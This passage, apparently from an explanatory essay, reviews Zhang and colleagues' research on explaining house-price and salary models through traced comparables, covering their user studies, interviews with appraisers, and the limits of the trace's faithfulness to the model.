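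It is harder to say whether the problem is in the model or the trace. The adjustments lower the price by about $29,000 in total, but the model's estimate for the subject is about $50,000 lower than its estimate for the comparable, so the trace matches the model only roughly in this example. The estimate from two adjusted comparables is $620,200 and the model's own estimate is $504,600, so an owner who took the first figure as an explanation of the second would be badly confused.

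### Whether traces help people estimate prices

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of using comparables: leaving them unadjusted, fitting a regression to them, adjusting them at constant rates from LIME, and tracing. They tested each on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. On the house data, they varied the number of comparables from one to eight and how different they were from the house being valued. Tracing came closest to the true prices and to the model's estimates, and its adjusted prices were the least spread out. Constant rates came next, and regression did about as badly as no adjustment. The other data sets showed similar patterns. These results are averages, so the trace for a particular house may still be poor, and Zhang and colleagues do not guarantee faithfulness.

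They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries, with each person using one of the four methods. After four practice cases with the answers revealed, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. People who used traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Two comparables were better than one, but errors increased between three and four. People did not rate traces as significantly more helpful or easier to use.

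This is good evidence that traced comparables help people estimate prices, but the study didn't test whether they understand the model. The interface gave participants an estimate calculated from the comparables, and that estimate was more accurate in the traced version, so participants could have done better just by staying close to it. A test of understanding would ask them to predict the model's price for a new house without help, as Colin and colleagues did with pictures.

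In an earlier study with 25 students, some stopped looking at the steps. One became convinced that the adjusted prices were right after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the expanded table. Others found the table overwhelming. But a participant with a real-estate background said changing one feature at a time matched how appraisers work, and another liked having fewer things to check at each step.

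### Houses that nobody sold

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five real-estate professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. The professionals liked small adjustments and one change at a time. One said that a large adjustment suggests the comparable was not similar enough. They cared less about prices moving steadily in one direction, because real adjustments often go up and down.

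They disagreed about the hypothetical in-between houses, whose prices came from the AI. One, who often struggled to find enough comparables, thought these houses could serve as extra references. Another objected that they "lack real market prices and aren't reliable", and that basing each adjustment on the previous one might add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interface should clearly label the houses as hypothetical.

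The objection is right about the market but matters less for explaining the model. The program prices a 3,000-square-foot house of grade 4 at $340,000 whether or not anyone has ever sold such a house, and the owner can learn something about the program from that price. The suggestion to use these houses as extra references is riskier, because an appraiser who counted the $340,000 house as another comparable would be using the program's own output as evidence that the program was right.
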